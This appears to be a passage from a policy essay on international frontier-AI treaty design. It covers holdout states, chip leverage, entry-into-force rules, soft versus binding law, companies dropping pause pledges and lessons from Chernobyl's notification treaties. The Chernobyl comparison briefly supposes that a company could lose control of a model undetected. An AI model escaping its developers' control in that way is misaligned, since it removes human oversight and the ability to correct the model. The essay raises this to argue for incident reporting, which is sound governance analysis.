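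The opposing view is that such a treaty restrains careful states and leaves their rivals free. The five European withdrawals from the mine ban treaty support this view, as does recent mine use by other countries. According to ABC News, the 2026 *Landmine Monitor* found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which are all outside the treaty, and by Ukraine, which is a member.

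The argument that a treaty without the United States or China would handicap its members is stronger for a ceiling on AI training than it was for the landmine ban. Countries that joined the landmine ban at least made their own land safer. A country that stops training large AI models gets no comparable benefit if the models it fears come from abroad. A training ceiling would also give companies such as France's Mistral a reason to move to the United States.

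The case against a treaty without the United States or China is weaker for rules on selling models. If members required safety tests before a model went on sale, American and Chinese companies would have to meet the same conditions as local ones. Members might get new models later than other countries, but their companies would not be at a disadvantage at home. A testing standard could also spread to non-members, because a company might prefer one test to several, just as the Pentagon designed its new weapons to fit the treaty's definition. But the United States took 17 years to bring its landmine policy close to the ban, then abandoned most of that policy with a single memorandum. Frontier AI changes too quickly for members to rely on a norm that takes that long to spread.

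### What could members use against holdouts?

Members can put states that stay out at a disadvantage rather than wait for a norm to develop. In the worked example, getting B to accept a rule of 7 would raise the willing states' score in the concentrated case from 1.05 to 3.5.

The usual model for drawing holdouts into a treaty is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and, later, exporting to them. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch. Every UN member has since joined.

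The Montreal Protocol's trade bans were a serious threat because the United States and the large European producers were members from the start, so a country that stayed out risked losing its main suppliers and customers. Industry was also developing substitutes for the controlled chemicals. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would lack the largest producers, so a similar trade ban would cut its own members off from the best models.

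Other countries' most valuable source of leverage is the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. South Korean companies dominate the specialised memory. China is especially vulnerable to losing these supplies. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory.

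This leverage would be much harder to use against the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons and the Netherlands on NATO, and ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say over where they go. The United States also decides how many Nvidia chips China may buy, and other suppliers could not block those sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that a rule introduced in January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips.

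Chip controls also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies can also use chips in foreign data centres without importing them, and Epoch AI does not count these chips in its smuggling estimate. A country also keeps the chips it already has, so a cut-off would take years to have its full effect.

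Treaty members could best influence American companies by restricting access to their markets. Five of these companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and all five earn a great deal abroad. Members could bar a company from selling AI services in their countries unless it followed the treaty's safety rules everywhere, including in its American data centres. The European Union already applies its AI rules to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there.

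A company could avoid a condition on sales by keeping its most capable models for internal use. The American government could also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A large bloc such as the EU might withstand that pressure, but a small country probably could not.

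Members could also reserve benefits for each other, such as shared computing power, safety research or early warnings of incidents. This worked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the nuclear powers were members and had technology to offer. Without the United States and China, the members of an AI treaty could offer those two countries little that they lacked. They could offer middle powers more, but middle powers could already download many Chinese models for free. Reserved benefits would therefore be more useful for keeping members in than for attracting the two main holdouts.

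### When should the treaty take effect?

A frontier AI treaty that took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it would give each of them a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty gives the same kind of veto to 44 states with nuclear reactors. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified the test ban, including 35 of those 44, but it is still not in force.

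UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists the nine states whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Each can use its veto to demand something else. Egypt has tied the treaty's entry into force to disarmament by the nuclear powers and to universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

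| Condition for taking effect | Example | Who can prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A number of states | Landmine ban: any 40 | No single state |
| Every state on a list | Nuclear test ban: 44 named states | Each state on the list |
| A number of states with a minimum share of the activity | Montreal Protocol: 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | Any state, or group of states, with more than a third |

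Requiring a minimum share can give one country a veto, even though it looks like a good compromise. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required ratification by industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

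For frontier AI, a threshold of two-thirds of computing power would give the United States a veto, since all other states together have only 28 per cent, but it would not give China one. To give China a veto too, the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent. The parties would then have to agree on China's share, which outsiders can only estimate, so naming the two countries would be simpler.

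The drafters could limit the damage from requiring US and Chinese ratification by applying that condition only to the training ceiling. Rules on testing and incident reports could take effect once 20 states had ratified. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America took a more flexible approach, setting demanding conditions for taking effect but letting each state waive them for itself. Mexico and most of the region did so and followed the rules from early on. Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not come fully under the treaty until 1994, after civilian governments had replaced their military rulers.

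## Should frontier AI rules start as soft norms or binding law?

Rules on incident reports and testing methods could start as soft norms, because governments and companies would give up little by following them. A limit on training would probably have to be binding from the start. By mid-2026, four leading AI companies had weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause dangerous development, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

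### What legal force adds

A rule is harder if it is legally binding, if its wording is precise, and if states let an outside body, such as a court or an inspectorate, apply it. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is binding and precise, but nobody inspects for compliance. The 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons are soft in all three ways.

The lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal make the standard case for softer forms of law in an essay that Ku and Diehl (2009) reprint in *International Law*. They accept that hard law makes a promise more credible, because breaking it has worse consequences. But soft norms are quicker and easier to agree on, and they leave each government with more control over its own policy. They are also easier to revise, which helps when nobody yet knows how a rule will work in practice, as is the case with frontier AI.

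Some scholars had found that states mostly kept their treaties although hardly anyone punished violations, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states choose which treaties to sign and avoid the ones they expect to break. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

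They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty offers more benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. One inequality captures the problem. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, B the benefit of cooperation in each period, and δ the value of the next period relative to this one. If the other side retaliates by withdrawing cooperation for T periods, a state has no reason to cheat as long as

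G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor, δ, at 0.95. If each period of retaliation costs a cheating country B, two periods outweigh a gain from cheating of up to about 1.85B, and permanent retaliation outweighs a gain of up to 19B. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

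The inequality has no term for whether an agreement is legally binding, so a binding treaty deters cheating only if it makes violations easier to detect or retaliation more certain. The model also fits frontier AI less well, because a country that gained a decisive lead from a secret training run might leave its rival unable to retaliate.

### What governments promised at Bletchley

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to work together to understand the risks and to keep meeting. The declaration set no limits and no deadline for regulation, so a government could hardly break it.

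*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes the Bletchley summit as the start of a consensus-building process. Governments kept meeting, but each of the next two summit declarations lacked the signature of one of the two leading powers. China did not sign the one in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the one in Paris in February 2025.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 nations made the more demanding promise to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In September 2026, Finland and Norway were still asking UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models crossed such thresholds, which suggests the ministers had made little progress.

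### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made more specific promises at the same summit. Sixteen signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

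| Promise | Likely cost to a company | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Low | 12 of 20 companies had published one by November 2025 |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Low, since each company chooses its own | Mostly in words that outsiders cannot check |
| Explain any later changes publicly | Low | Anthropic did; xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for some changes |
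| Stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Potentially very high | Four leading companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause |

Two sources agree on the count of published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by an organisation that evaluates AI models, names 12 companies with frameworks and six signatories without one. Two other signatories also fell short. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the same eight shortfalls, including all three Chinese signatories. Z.ai and the French company Mistral had still published no framework by June 2026.

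A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify.

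The standard is severe for such a young industry, and the scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best clause its peers had already written on each point. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more than they did. A company that chooses its own thresholds can choose ones it expects to meet.

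### When a promise became expensive

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the implied promise to pause and moved its strictest requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

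Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the hardest security requirements alone. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

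Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy was less firm than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The company left its existing safeguards in place and began publishing regular risk reports.

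Anthropic followed the Seoul rule on transparency about changes by explaining its reasons at length, but in the same document it withdrew from something very close to the Seoul promise to stop. The commitments allowed this because they said that companies' approaches "may evolve", and soft norms that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken.

Other companies moved in the same direction. Stelling and colleagues found that a 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors already offer. If several companies judge themselves this way, one company's weaker safeguards lower the standard for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, replies that a fixed threshold would penalise a careful company whose rivals carried on.

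The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns against dangerous AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades may therefore be harsher than another panel's. The finding about pause pledges is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic announced its own change.

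The arguments for and against fixed thresholds both imply that a rule would have to cover a company's competitors too, because one company would lose too much by keeping a promise to stop alone. Those competitors include Chinese companies, which no American law can reach directly.

### How the frameworks became law

The voluntary frameworks had one lasting effect. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to have such frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The state passed its law in September 2025, only 16 months after the Seoul summit.

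These laws support Abbott and Snidal's view that soft norms can prepare the way for binding ones. Companies had already shown that such frameworks were feasible, so legislators did not have to invent them. The Future of Life Institute also found that five companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a separate compliance document to meet its legal duties, and its more ambitious goals are in a different one. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting a minimum standard themselves.

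### From guidelines to treaties after Chernobyl

Governments turned a soft norm into binding law much faster in 1986. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to prepare for accidents that might affect several countries. It published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

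The Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). But when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the first serious test of the guidelines, the Soviet government did not notify other countries. They found out two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity.

On 21 May, the IAEA's board ordered work on binding agreements. Government experts drafted two that summer, and states adopted both on 26 September. One of these, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a country to report an accident that could spread dangerous radioactivity across a border. It needed the consent of only three states, so it took effect on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. It now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear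 Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

States could agree quickly partly because the two conventions required so little of them. Under the second, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a country that is asked for help decides whether to give any. States also left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. Neither convention made reactors safer, and states did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. That treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

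| Condition in 1986 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A draft that governments already knew | Partly: state and European laws define serious incidents |
| Harm that other countries could detect themselves | Uncertain |
| A body that could convene negotiators within weeks | The General Assembly could, but no specialised agency exists |
| Both superpowers wanted an agreement | Yes for an incident channel, no for limits |
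| Duties that cost little | Yes for reporting, no for a training limit |

A convention on reporting AI incidents therefore looks achievable after a shock. Negotiators could start from existing state rules. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

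The comparison with Chernobyl is weakest on detection. Sweden could measure Soviet radioactivity at home, but if a company lost control of a model on its own servers, foreign governments might not notice, and neither might the company. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident. If that was true, a binding duty to report would have made little difference in the first days.

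A shock would also have to be large enough to make governments act and small enough to recover from. The main international response to the break-in at Hugging Face was speeches and appeals. Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible, in which case governments could not learn from the first accident as they did from Chernobyl. Drafting a convention beforehand takes little effort and would save time if a smaller accident came first.

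### Drafting first and deciding on legal force later

Negotiators in Geneva are now testing another way to combine soft norms and binding law. Under the November 2026 mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts will write an instrument before the CCW parties decide whether to make it binding.

This keeps reluctant states in the talks. Russia and the United States would not have accepted a mandate for a protocol, but they agreed to help write a text that might become one. A government can explore the details before it commits, and it may find the rules less burdensome than it feared. Even if the parties never settle the legal form, the text could be useful. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. The General Assembly has put off deciding whether to turn them into a treaty ever since,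 but courts cite them regularly.

The objection to deferring the decision on whether a text will be binding is that a reluctant state gets two vetoes. It can demand weaker wording in exchange for its agreement, then still refuse to make the text binding. Supporters of a treaty would then have accepted a weaker text and gained nothing in return. Something similar happened in Geneva in the autumn of 2026, when Russia and the United States weakened the Group's report and then opposed a protocol. Even when the decision is deferred, negotiators may still argue about it during drafting, as the dispute over "shall" and "should" in the paragraph on manufacturing showed.

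The objection is stronger on the evidence so far. The articles on state responsibility were useful without a treaty because they largely described law that already bound states, so courts could apply them as existing law. A new restriction on autonomous weapons would not have that basis. The best test will come in 2028. If Russia and the United States accept a protocol in return for the weaker text, the concessions will have achieved something.

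Supporters could protect themselves by agreeing to weaker wording only if the instrument is binding, and keeping the stronger wording if it is voluntary. A state that wanted weaker wording would then have to accept a legally binding text.

For frontier AI, soft norms suit technical standards much better than limits. A common method for testing models is useful even if it isn't binding, but a training ceiling has to be binding to be useful, and it could be out of date before drafting ends.

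### Designs between the two poles

A treaty can set binding duties and put the technical details in an annex that is easy to change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on their list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds every member without further ratification. The 1974 convention on safety at sea goes further by letting technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping.

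An AI treaty would need frequent changes of this kind. Suppose it required governments to give notice of every training run above 10²⁵ operations. If each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability, the annex would have to lower that threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The parties could write this schedule into the annex from the start, so that the threshold would fall unless a state found allies to stop it.

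The main difficulty is that governments dislike signing up to rules that others can change. The shipping convention's amendment formula would not reassure China, because if it counted computing power instead of ships, the United States could block any amendment alone with its 72 per cent share, while China would need many allies.

The European Union's AI Act uses a related design. It sets binding duties for AI companies, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them until formal standards are ready. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only one chapter, but both must still comply with the Act. States could do the same internationally by pairing a short treaty that requires safety testing with a manual that experts update every few months.

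A framework convention postpones the hard duties. States first agree on a goal, regular meetings and exchanges of data, and then negotiate protocols with specific limits. They adopted the ozone convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Climate negotiators were slower. They adopted a framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and the protocol did not take effect until 2005.

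A framework like the CCW gives states a place to negotiate but doesn't make them agree. A framework would suit frontier AI if the United States and China accepted incident reporting now and wanted to leave training limits for later. The risk is that governments could cite it as proof of action while companies kept training more capable models.

The third design is a soft norm with a fixed date for making it binding. The rules on pesticide exports come close to this. In 1985, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code of conduct, which Ku and Diehl cite as a typical soft instrument. Four years later, it added a rule that countries should be able to refuse imports of certain dangerous pesticides. At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments set a target of full participation in this system by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. They adopted a treaty in 1998, and it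 took effect in 2004.

Those governments met the target for a treaty text, but they would have faced no penalty for missing it. A deadline has more force if the rule becomes binding on that date unless states act to stop it. Because international law generally binds a state only with its consent, each government would have to consent in advance by ratifying a treaty whose duties stayed voluntary until the chosen date. Reluctant governments could still refuse, but the others would find out before weakening the text to win their support.
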